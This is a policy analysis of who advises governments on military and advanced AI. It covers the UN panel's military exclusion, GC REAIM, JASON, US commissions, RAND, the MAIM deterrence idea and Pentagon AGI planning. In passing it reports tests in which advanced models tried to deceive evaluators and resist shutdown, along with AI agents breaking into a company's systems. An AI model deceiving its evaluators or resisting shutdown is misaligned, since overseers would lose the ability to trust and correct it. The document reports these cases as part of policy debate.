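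GC REAIM was set up to examine military AI, but it also makes recommendations to the civilian companies that the civilian panel studies. It asks developers of general-purpose AI to build safeguards against unlawful repurposing and to create ways of tracking when armed forces repurpose their systems.

The legal difference is the hardest of these points to answer, but it may justify only a division of labour within one body. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 lets the UN panel set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. If the panel's remit allowed it, military lawyers and weapons engineers could form one group while the others worked on medicine or labour markets.

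### Forums that already have the job

A new body that addressed weapons would overlap with existing forums. States discuss autonomous weapons in the Geneva expert group and in the First Committee. The UN Secretary-General published a first report on military AI in 2025, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026, according to SIPRI. Disarmament diplomats could reasonably ask why scientists with no mandate from those forums should reopen questions that states have spent years on.

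Narrow military agreements have also succeeded in arms control. In 1972, after a series of accidents between their forces in the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met. GC REAIM credits it with dramatically reducing the risk of unintended clashes, because it dealt with one way a war that neither side wanted could start. The commissioners propose a similar, legally binding agreement to prevent incidents involving AI, with some transparency in peacetime.

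Such an agreement would be hard to negotiate in a meeting that also had to settle copyright and the labelling of deepfakes. The naval agreement's drafters did benefit from borrowing standards and good practice from civilian shipping, but they could do that without merging the negotiations.

GC REAIM points out that international efforts have mostly dealt with either civilian AI or autonomous weapons and have neglected much of what lies between, such as software that helps plan military campaigns. The Geneva expert group's mandate doesn't cover these uses. The informal exchanges of 2026 were broader, but Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain* (2026) described proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary pledges, with no consensus.

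The existing forums are also meetings of diplomats, whose mandate is to negotiate rather than to assess evidence. If a delegate wants to know how often a targeting system makes mistakes, nobody in the room has the job of finding out. The existence of these forums is therefore a much stronger argument against a joint negotiation than against a joint scientific panel. GC REAIM supported creating a similar panel for military AI, which would assess the evidence while keeping the two subjects separate.

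### One word for many systems

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), mostly philosophers and engineers at the Hamburg University of Technology, object to advice about "AI" in general. Using the armed forces as their test case, they examine decision-support systems, autonomous weapons, swarms, logistics and office work, and conclude that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. They argue that policymakers should therefore name the kind of system they mean and regulate that.

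Facial-recognition systems and attack drones raise different questions. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, says it has collected 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, and has offered its services to Ukraine. The obvious questions are whether it was legal to collect the images and how often the matches are wrong. The question about collecting images doesn't apply to a drone that loses radio contact with its operator and completes the last part of its attack on its own, but people do need to know what the drone will do if a bus drives in front of the target.

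If findings don't carry over between two military systems, they are even less likely to carry over from a customer-service chatbot to a torpedo. A joint body might then limit itself to statements about AI in general, most of which would be too vague to be useful. This is probably the most interesting argument for separation, because it doesn't depend on current politics in Moscow or Washington.

But the argument also counts against the UN's division between military and civilian AI. Wood and colleagues point out that hospitals use decision-support systems too, and one of the main worries about these systems is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis makes much the same mistake as an officer who accepts a wrong target, while an army's payroll software has far less in common with its missiles. The argument therefore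 favours sorting AI by type of system, which would put some military and civilian uses in the same group. Wood and colleagues say their conclusion applies well beyond the military.

As a compromise, GC REAIM rated twelve kinds of military activity by how far their use of AI differs from civilian use. It also considered how much harm a failure could do, how heavily a system relies on machine learning, and whether its errors could spread to other systems.

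| Difference from civilian use | Military activities |
|---|---|
| Low | Policy; personnel and legal work; procurement; logistics; medicine |
| Moderate | Research and testing; training |
| Moderate to high | Intelligence and surveillance; technology that enhances soldiers' abilities |
| High | Command, control and communications; weapons and the vehicles that carry them; cyber and information operations |

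The ratings are only expert judgements from the commissioners' discussions, but they show that separate treatment is much easier to justify for some military uses than for others. Army medicine, for example, is safety-critical, but the commissioners gave it lower priority because it overlaps heavily with civilian medicine.

The high rating for cyber operations now looks the most doubtful. In the Hugging Face breach, one civilian company's software attacked another company without any military involvement. GC REAIM's own examples also show that ordinary models can be used for unusual military tasks. Researchers at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama, a model that anyone can download. Another Chinese team used a DeepSeek model to simulate battles.

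### How the UN text came to exclude military AI

The exclusion is older than the panel, which originated in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that world leaders adopted in September 2024. An August draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) already limited its goals to "actions we undertake to achieve it in the non-military domain".

The Compact's fourth paragraph uses the phrase without defining it. Karakhanyan, writing on a mailing list of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, asked whether it covered national security in general or only active fighting. She also asked about the use of soldiers against civilians during unrest.

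In 2025 diplomats in New York negotiated the UN General Assembly resolution that would create the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for governments and others. In the second revision of the draft, the limit appeared only in the description of the Compact, whose actions were "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". That wording did not directly stop the panel from studying weapons, although a cautious lawyer might have advised against it.

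The third revision, dated 24 June, applied the limit to the new resolution itself. In this version, the UN General Assembly text "focuses on artificial intelligence in the non-military domain" and "does not touch" its development or use for military purposes. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* called the new wording an explicit clarification. The wording still left some room for argument, because a resolution can focus on one subject without barring the body it creates from examining another.

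The fourth revision, of 17 July, closed that gap by replacing "focuses on" with "limited to" and extending the limit from the resolution to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly adopted nearly the same wording on 26 August as resolution 79/325.

The clause is in the resolution's preamble, where UN drafters usually put background. The panel's mandate, set out in the first numbered paragraph, is to assess AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", with no exception for armed forces. The members have still treated the limit as binding, though a bolder panel might have tried to assess military AI anyway. Their caution is probably wise, given the review due in 2027.

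It's much harder to establish who wanted the exclusion. The drafts don't attribute changes to particular states, and neither does Digital Watch's account of the third revision. A week before that revision appeared, Global Partners Digital (2025), which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, reported that China and the G77, the large bloc of developing countries, couldn't support the text as it stood. The timing might suggest that they wanted the exclusion, but the objections it described were about help for developing countries and the primacy of governments over other participants, not weapons.

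A vote in November doesn't show who asked for a phrase in June, although Russia's later opposition to the military resolutions and the American record make both countries obvious suspects. The simplest explanation is that negotiators carried over a limit that world leaders had already accepted in the Compact and closed its loopholes. States that guard their military secrets would have welcomed this. So might states that want strong disarmament talks and don't want a civilian panel to become an excuse for neglecting them.

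Negotiators weakened the civilian plans while they tightened the military exclusion, which is discouraging for any diplomats who hoped that removing military AI would make the civilian side more ambitious. The third revision planned a separate resolution on AI governance before the review of the Compact in 2027. The fourth replaced that with a declaration, and the final text asks only for consultations to agree on "common understandings".

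### A scope based on the technology

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* divides the subject differently. It covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI, and its abstract doesn't mention weapons or armed forces, even to exclude them. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. For this edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed.

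A report limited to general-purpose AI excludes much military AI without needing a political clause. It can leave to others a gun turret whose software can only recognise drones. It would still cover a language model that summarises intelligence for a military commander, because the model is general-purpose AI whoever uses it.

Governments also gave these authors full discretion over the content, whereas the General Assembly limited which users of AI the UN panel could consider. An official designing a new advisory body could define its scope by the kind of system instead. That would meet part of Wood and colleagues' objection and let scientists keep following a risk when the military uses the system. But it might deter the governments that accepted the UN panel because it excluded military AI.

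### What the weapons inquiries recommended

If separation works as its supporters hope, a body that deals only with military AI should give more precise advice about it than a general one. GC REAIM, one such body, had more than a year to do its work, with 17 commissioners and a chair, former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun. Its first core recommendation is to ground military AI in ethics and international law. It also calls for national policies that keep people responsible for a system from its design to its retirement, backed by training and rigorous testing. Two further recommendations are to create a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts to share knowledge.

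The remaining proposal, and the most striking, is that states should agree, "at a legally binding level", to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. According to GC REAIM, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all made commitments of this kind, so the proposal would make those commitments legally binding. But the commissioners add that states could do this through national policy declarations or an international agreement. The next government can usually withdraw a policy declaration, so the text is weaker than its heading.

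GC REAIM's main idea is "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start instead of leaving it to the soldier who uses it. Its report recommends that developers keep records of training data, settings and human interventions so that investigators can trace mistakes. It also recommends that engineers test systems more often if they keep learning. The software could also refer morally difficult choices to a person, or show an operator the evidence that its own recommendation might be wrong.

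This is far more practical than the single box that the UN Advisory Body gave to weapons in 2024, and it's the best evidence here that specialists add something. But it isn't clearly stronger, because the Advisory Body called for a treaty on autonomous weapons and none of GC REAIM's five core recommendations does. Governments were also involved despite the narrow remit. The defence ministries of Britain, the Netherlands, Spain, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya commented on drafts. The report doesn't show what changes, if any, they brought about, and a commission that wants armies to follow its advice has good reason to consult them.

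Britain's House of Lords also treated weapons as a separate subject. In *Proceed with Caution*, published in December 2023, its AI in Weapon Systems Committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to lead international efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications. The nuclear proposal went further than GC REAIM's, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. GC REAIM thinks AI might make nuclear crises safer if it gives leaders earlier warning and more time to think, but warns that AI could also make nuclear systems easier to manipulate.

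The civilian debate about AI comes up even in inquiries confined to weapons. In written evidence to the British Parliament in 2023, Thompson Chengeta, who later became a GC REAIM commissioner, argued that principles for autonomous weapons should include freedom from racial discrimination, which is also a familiar concern about police software and hiring tools.

### AGI in a military report

In the foreword to the GC REAIM report, Yun describes the races towards AGI and superintelligence as "well underway" and promises recommendations that will stay relevant as AI develops towards AGI. The body of the report, however, covers AGI and existential risk only in a one-paragraph box, where the commissioners call the idea of machines escaping human control and subjugating or eliminating humanity "speculative". They seem more interested in how talk of an AGI race is already affecting relations between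 states.

This follows from their own rule that advisers shouldn't base claims about risk on what AI could "potentially do" or on unverified claims about its abilities. The rule is good advice for an army buying a targeting system, since manufacturers exaggerate. It works badly for catastrophic risk, because there may be no proof until the catastrophe happens.

The commissioners don't apply the rule consistently either. They discuss drone swarms that might kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, and the fear that AGI could help find submarines at sea and so threaten the nuclear forces that countries rely on to retaliate. These possibilities are also speculative, but they look like familiar military problems, whereas a machine that stops obeying its owners does not. Commissioners who are mostly military, legal and policy experts may find that risk harder to relate to what they know.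 The commission didn't lack expertise on the subject, because one commissioner, Russell, has written a book on the problem of controlling AI.

Just before the box, the report links the two subjects directly. A state that pursues advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals could end up with a very capable system whose goals don't match those of the people in charge. The commissioners say this could seriously threaten human society, but none of their core recommendations addresses this risk. The closest is a line about "termination obligations" in the detailed guidance. A footnote explains the underlying principle that people should switch off a system they can no longer control.

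GC REAIM wants to address gaps of this kind by having its proposed expert network work closely with the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, so that each side can learn from the other. Supporters of separation would probably also recommend cooperation, and it might be enough for questions about testing or documentation. But if GC REAIM's experts asked the panel what would happen when an army lost control of a general-purpose model, the panel would have to decide whether its remit allowed it to answer.

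## How defence advisers treat advanced AI

GC REAIM warned about states that seek a decisive advantage through AI, but many defence advisers worry more about states that hold back. They think that if a rival gets the advantage first, it will hardly matter how responsibly the other states behaved. They therefore count falling behind among the leading risks of AI and want defence ministries and security agencies to take charge of the subject.

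In 2017, scientists advising the Pentagon thought it should spend very little on AGI. By 2024, a congressional commission wanted a national crash programme to build it. Expectations about the technology had changed enormously, but advisers were still mainly asking how America could stay ahead.

### The argument from strategic advantage

The argument depends on four assumptions. The first is that very capable AI would give its owner a large and lasting lead in war, intelligence and industry. The second is that rivals will build it whatever the United States does. The third is that the United States and its allies, and perhaps everyone else, would be worse off if China had that lead. The fourth is that the leading country can keep its own system under control.

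Defence advisers have usually said least about how to keep advanced AI under control. Their best reply is that a large lead gives a country time for testing. A country that is two years ahead can test for a year and still be ahead. But the extra time only helps if the country uses it, and a government that has told voters it's in a race will find it hard to stop for a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that a crash programme to build advanced AI lowers the chance that a rival gets there first by 20 percentage points but raises the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by two. The programme is worth it only if losing control would be less than ten times as bad as losing the race. Someone who thinks loss of control could mean extinction will judge it far more than ten times as bad, while someone who considers it science fiction will say the programme adds no such risk. Nobody has measured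 any of these quantities, so an adviser's conclusion depends mostly on their starting assumptions.

### JASON and the "uninformed" threat

JASON is a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the US government on defence since 1960. In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked them to explain recent progress in AI and how it might relate to AGI. They replied in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

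The Pentagon office was keener on AGI than its advisers were. In its request, the office said that robots worked reasonably well in orderly, predictable settings but badly in the uncertain ones that matter to armed forces, and that "we must develop the science base" for AGI. It also asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs they needed. JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no", because researchers were still making progress one domain at a time.

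JASON was harsher about the people who feared AGI. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had both warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and JASON wrote that most computer scientists found such claims "at best uninformed". It argued that the warnings came from predictions about AGI, a small research area that the methods then transforming AI might affect only modestly. It also quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no imminent threat and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future.

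The report made a useful distinction between machines that are autonomous because they follow rules without choosing goals and machines that choose their own goals. A South Korean sentry robot, for example, can ask a stranger for a password and shoot if the answer is wrong. JASON called such machines "in no sense a step" towards AGI because they only follow rules, however complicated. Much the same distinction explains why weapons diplomats and the UN's scientific panel mean different things by "loss of control".

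JASON recommended that the Pentagon keep its AGI research "modest" and put significant money into AI that helps people do their jobs better. This advice was reasonable given the evidence in 2016, but it was a poor guide to the next decade. JASON looked at which research areas were growing and assumed that general abilities would have to come from the area labelled AGI. Those abilities came largely from deep learning, which JASON had described as advancing domain by domain. Within six years, language models built with deep learning could write essays and computer code, and by 2026 AI agents had broken into a company's systems.

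Other parts of the report have aged much better. JASON worried about what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, verifiability and "attackability", and judged deep learning weak on all of them. Neural networks fail in ways that people have very little intuition for. JASON said a commercial product that meets 80 per cent of a need may be good enough, but many military systems have to meet the other 20 per cent too. The Pentagon had also asked whether anyone could verify that AI agents would do what people wanted, and JASON answered in an appendix that methods for checking this were immature.

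JASON dismissed the fear of runaway AI while admitting that nobody could yet check how AI agents would behave. These positions are consistent only if the agents stay fairly weak.

JASON's mistake is hard to blame on its defence sponsor, which wanted more AGI research than JASON recommended. The group also had contact with worried experts. Stuart Russell, who later served on GC REAIM, briefed it on the prospects for general intelligence. Secret information did not mislead the group either, because every briefing was unclassified and most came from academics.

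Advisers outside the Pentagon drew different lessons from much the same public evidence. In October 2016 the White House science office recommended research on longer-term AI capabilities and ways to manage them, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, which has long warned about AGI, welcomed the recommendation. A few months later, MIRI (2017) contrasted JASON's view with that of the World Economic Forum, which wrote in its annual report on global risks that it might be "morally obligatory" to consider how to avoid existential threats from a self-improving system. JASON had mainly asked whether AGI was making progress, while the Forum asked what would happen if it did, which a low probability doesn't settle.

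Working for the military affected how JASON weighed one ordinary harm, the loss of jobs. Civilian reports on AI usually count job losses against the technology, but JASON told the Pentagon that it would be a benefit if machines displaced soldiers.

### A commission against a weapons treaty

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The commission published its final report, which Just Security put at nearly 800 pages, in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was his deputy. The *Final Report* lists 15 members, who also included senior figures from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

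The commissioners wanted the government to buy and build much more AI. They recommended $40 billion of federal investment and called it "a modest down payment", according to ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*. They also rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor currently in America's interests.

The commission's main reasons for opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons were legal and strategic. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* quotes its view that "properly designed and tested" autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, and that armies have already used some that do. The commission also expected a treaty to deprive the United States and its allies of useful weapons without restraining their adversaries.

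The strategic reason is stronger if inspectors can't check compliance, and software is hard to inspect. But the same reasoning would rule out almost any limit on military software, including limits that America might badly want China to accept.

The commissioners didn't go that far, but they wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The Cipher Brief called this one of their most dramatic recommendations. That promise would be at least as hard to verify as a ban on autonomous weapons. The difference is presumably that every nuclear power has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war, so it would give up little by keeping the promise. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should keep control of the decision.

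The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence favoured spending on AI but also worried about accidents. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* devotes a chapter to them. The commissioners feared that wars could escalate unintentionally because systems fail, react to each other in unforeseen ways or confuse their operators, and because faster fighting leaves less time to calm things down. HSToday lists two further proposals for reducing the risk from such weapons: forums where competitors could discuss how AI affects crises, and international standards for developing, testing and using the weapons.

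These proposals address machines that could start a war while following their instructions, not AGI or systems that escape the control of the people who run them. The commissioners' concerns were therefore much closer to those of the weapons diplomats they disagreed with than to those of the researchers who worry about AGI.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how trade and economic relations with China affect American national security. AI is only one of its subjects, but the first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was about AGI. All 12 members voted for the report.

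In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defence would also give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the defence procurement system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

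The commission said people generally define AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two halves of this definition don't match, because a machine that equals people is very different from one that beats the best of them at everything, which many researchers would call superintelligence. If Congress had funded the programme, it would have been buying something much stronger, and probably much harder to control, than the word AGI usually suggests. The two actions that the commission spelled out deal with money and supplies, and neither deals with keeping the system under control.

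Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to move first. He compared the project with the Apollo programme and the space race. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that history often favours the countries that exploit a new technology first. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces. Companies like Palantir could expect to benefit from a national AI programme, although this doesn't refute his argument.

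Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, described the commission as well respected in Washington and said its recommendation had immediately caught the attention of AI policy researchers. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, criticised the commission for proposing a militarised race based on "threadbare evidence".

The criticism is fair, at least about China. The report's introduction describes large Chinese subsidies for AI, but it lists AI alongside batteries, aviation and robotics, and doesn't mention a Chinese project to build AGI. China might have had one anyway. But the case for a race depends heavily on a rival that is also racing, and subsidies for a broad list of industries are weak evidence of that. The historical comparison isn't reassuring either, because the original Manhattan Project began from a fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and Germany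 never came close.

### RAND's five problems

RAND, a research institute that began as an air force project and still does much work for the Pentagon, offered a broader view a few months later, in February 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd asked what governments would have to deal with if AGI arrived, without predicting when it would or promising that it would.

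AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's defences or a way to find all its submarines. It might also shift power more slowly, by making one country's economy, science or armed forces far more productive than another's. It could help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction. AGI systems might act independently enough to count as players in world affairs, and people might lose control of them. The pursuit of AGI could also make the world unstable even if nobody builds it, because a government that believes its rival is about to succeed may attack first.

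This list is more useful to a minister than a recommendation to race, because a policy can help with one problem and make another worse. A Manhattan Project for AGI might give America the wonder weapon, and perhaps a stronger economy, but it would do little about the threat from amateurs with pathogens unless the government also guarded the models closely. It would almost certainly frighten China, and if it led engineers to hurry, it would also make loss of control more likely. Mitre and Predd complained that people in the debate often focus on one problem and propose remedies that ignore or worsen the others.

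RAND's paper also shows that defence-minded analysts can examine armed forces and runaway AI together, since it includes both in its list of five problems. The UN's scientific panel can't consider all five, because two are largely about what armies would do. RAND was writing for the United States, though, so its list is about threats to American security. An African government deciding what to do about AGI would need to add the risk that the United States itself becomes too powerful.

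### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Eric Schmidt returned to the subject in a paper with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued against a Manhattan Project for AI but supported keeping America strong in the field.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state close to building superintelligence would terrify its rivals, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it, which could kill them all. The rivals would therefore try to stop the project, first by spying on it and then by sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, they might bomb the data centres. A state that expected all this would have no good reason to race for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and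 says it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers.

To keep this arrangement stable, they proposed that states make clear how they would respond at each stage, build data centres away from cities, and get better at monitoring each other's projects. Alongside deterrence, they proposed keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and strengthening America's economy and armed forces, partly by making more chips and drones at home.

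On this account, a crash programme is dangerous even for a country that cares only about itself, because a huge government facility in the desert would be easy to see and would invite an attack. Advisers who want a race have to explain why China would do nothing to stop it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has serious weaknesses. A nuclear strike is obvious, but there are no agreed outward signs of an attempt at AI dominance. A company might make its largest advance through a better algorithm, which satellites could not detect. Sabotage might only delay a project, particularly if the developers keep copies of their work in many places. A missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would start a war, so the threat of one may not be believable until it is too late to carry out.

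Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that MAIM would be as stable as its name suggests. David Abecassis of MIRI was more favourable, but argued that deterrence would need clearer red lines, set earlier in an AI project's development. I would take a version with agreed inspections more seriously because it would rely less on guesswork, but it would start to resemble an arms control treaty.

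### The Pentagon's committee and the president's task force

In December 2025, the U.S. Congress told the Pentagon to form a committee that would prepare it for AI systems more advanced than any in existence, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The requirement is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. An earlier Senate bill had put AGI in the committee's name.

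The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the officials responsible for intelligence, procurement, research and money. Congress gave them a broad remit. They must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing very advanced AI, and for reducing its risks
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
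- assess how America's adversaries might pursue and use AGI, and plan defences against it
- study how advanced AI would affect commanders in the field
- propose safeguards, including ways for people to override an AI system

Eight years after JASON advised a modest interest in AGI, the law required the Pentagon's most senior leaders to plan for it. The duty to consider human override is also more concrete than most civilian bodies' recommendations. But the committee has to advise on AI that the Pentagon or its enemies use. Congress didn't ask it whether anyone should build AGI, or what to do if an American company lost control of a civilian system. The UN panel has roughly the opposite gap, since it can study civilian systems like that one but its remit excludes military AI.

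The Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reported that by 30 June they could find no public sign that the Pentagon had done so or that the members had met, but noted that the law doesn't require it to announce either. Senator Jim Banks had written in March to ask for a briefing on the plans, with an emphasis on competition with China.

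Basumallik and colleagues had other doubts about the committee, because Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only that it meet once a quarter and report by 31 January 2027. It might meet just three or four times before then. Its busy members may pass the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the hard disagreements. On the other hand, the Pentagon has used similar committees to push through changes in software and autonomous systems, and this one can continue until the end of 2027. The unclassified part of its report will be public.

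In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already told Pentagon officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. This is an almost complete statement of the argument from strategic advantage, and critics who put present harms first object that it gives officials permission to lower safety standards. Hegseth may be right about some uses, such as software for ordering spare parts, but as a general rule his instruction would also cover the AGI systems that the committee is supposed to prepare for.

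Congress has been more cautious. In the same defence act, it told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. It also ordered standard assessments of the department's major AI systems, but the first aren't due until January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that systems don't count as major if they have fewer than 500 users a year or are still in research. The Pentagon's most powerful model could therefore be exempt while a handful of people are testing it.

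Staffing is a problem even for offices that have existed for years. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported on an audit of the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

Security agencies have gained influence over civilian AI. In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects government secrets, a role in arranging secure deployment of the most advanced models. The Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency share the task. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order ties security to keeping America's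 lead in AI.

In October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not just for machines far cleverer than people. Some experts told him the term was more aspirational than accurate.

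Trump said the task force would make sure that America "continues to lead the World" and would protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It would consult consumer groups, religious organisations and AI companies. The members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, as a joint head, so the task force isn't purely a security body.

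The Super Intelligence Force started work in mid-October with 120 days to report, and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This was tougher than the policy of a few weeks earlier. In late September the White House had announced a voluntary accord with the industry, and the vice president had praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

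Wasinger and Yang (2026) argue in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that the force should go further and prepare for other safeguards to fail. They don't expect the dispute over safety, innovation and China to end soon, and they cite tests in which advanced models tried to deceive their evaluators and resist shutdown. They make a defence case for taking loss of control seriously that doesn't require anyone to give up the AI race.

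### Advice in China and Europe

In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and encouraged civilian and military researchers to share their work. American advisers often cite this plan. They less often cite China's 2021 position paper on military AI, which urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. Either document could be a poor guide to what Chinese generals hear from their own advisers, whose work is mostly secret. Published American advice could be a poor guide for Chinese readers too, but they could reasonably conclude from the Manhattan Project recommendation that the United States was the one racing.

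European governments have mostly left advanced AI to civilian ministries and given defence a supporting role. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would focus on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The institute is part of the science ministry but works with the defence ministry's laboratory. This gives civilian scientists some access to military expertise without asking them to help win a race to build AGI. Britain also has less to lose from this arrangement, because the government doesn't expect to build AGI before the United States or China.

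### Expertise, power and bias

Defence bodies have more power than the UN panel, which can only describe risks that governments may ignore. The leaders of the Pentagon's steering committee can change what the department buys and how it tests those purchases, and companies that want military contracts have good reason to comply. Clayton's task force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. If an AI system escaped control, the security agencies would probably matter far more than the UN panel's 40 scientists.

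Their advantage in expertise is less clear. JASON relied on academics whom a civilian panel could also have invited. The China commission heard 59 witnesses at six hearings in 2024, but had to cover consumer goods, the Middle East and military stockpiles as well as new technology. The steering committee's members know a great deal about running armed forces but may know very little about how AI models work. Secret intelligence on China's progress would be valuable because the argument from strategic advantage depends on it, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

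The evidence on bias is mixed too. JASON did not share its sponsor's enthusiasm for AGI, and Schmidt's own commission recommended talks with rivals and human control of nuclear weapons. Defence sponsorship doesn't force advisers to recommend a race, but it does tend to influence whose losses they consider. A commission with a mandate to study the threat from China will closely examine the chance that China wins, but it has no particular duty to consider an accident in California that harms both countries.

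The steering committee could correct some of this in its report, because Congress asked it for safeguards as well as forecasts about adversaries. Its most informative contribution would be a list of conditions under which the Pentagon would refuse to deploy an advanced system, even if it believed China was about to deploy one.

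## The case for putting present harms first

Congress asked the Pentagon's steering committee to plan for AI systems that don't exist yet. Many critics think advisers should start with the systems that companies, public agencies and armies use now, because these are already harming people. Employers screen job applicants with software that has learned from past discrimination, police forces use similar tools to predict crime, and military officers choose targets from computer-generated lists.

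AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions in Europe, has set out one of the fullest versions of this position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how much attention AGI gets when very capable models already need governing. They would rather governments assess whether a system threatens people's rights, and journalists investigate algorithmic discrimination and the working conditions of the people who train AI.

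Part of their case is that there is better evidence about present harms than about extinction risk. An auditor can measure how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women, but the usual estimates of extinction risk come from expert opinion, since nobody can observe repeated attempts to build AGI. Loi and colleagues think that putting these opinions into formulas makes them seem more precise than they are.

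Critics who put present harms first particularly object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. On that view, if extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a 1 per cent chance of it outweighs any number of biased decisions, and a living person's right to fair treatment counts for almost nothing. This is a serious objection to longtermism, but people can fear extinction without being longtermists. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1 per cent chance of killing them all is 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. The 1 per cent is still a guess, though, so the 80 million figure is no more reliable.

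Loi and colleagues also point to money and influence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. It also ran a fellowship that in 2022 placed a specialist with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. A rule against discrimination would cost AI companies money now, while warning about superintelligence costs them little, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't.

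Their last complaint is that people who talk about AGI treat it as inevitable, so they debate how to align it but never whether to build it. This is a fair criticism of some company executives, but much less fair of FLI, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development.

### Weapons among the present harms

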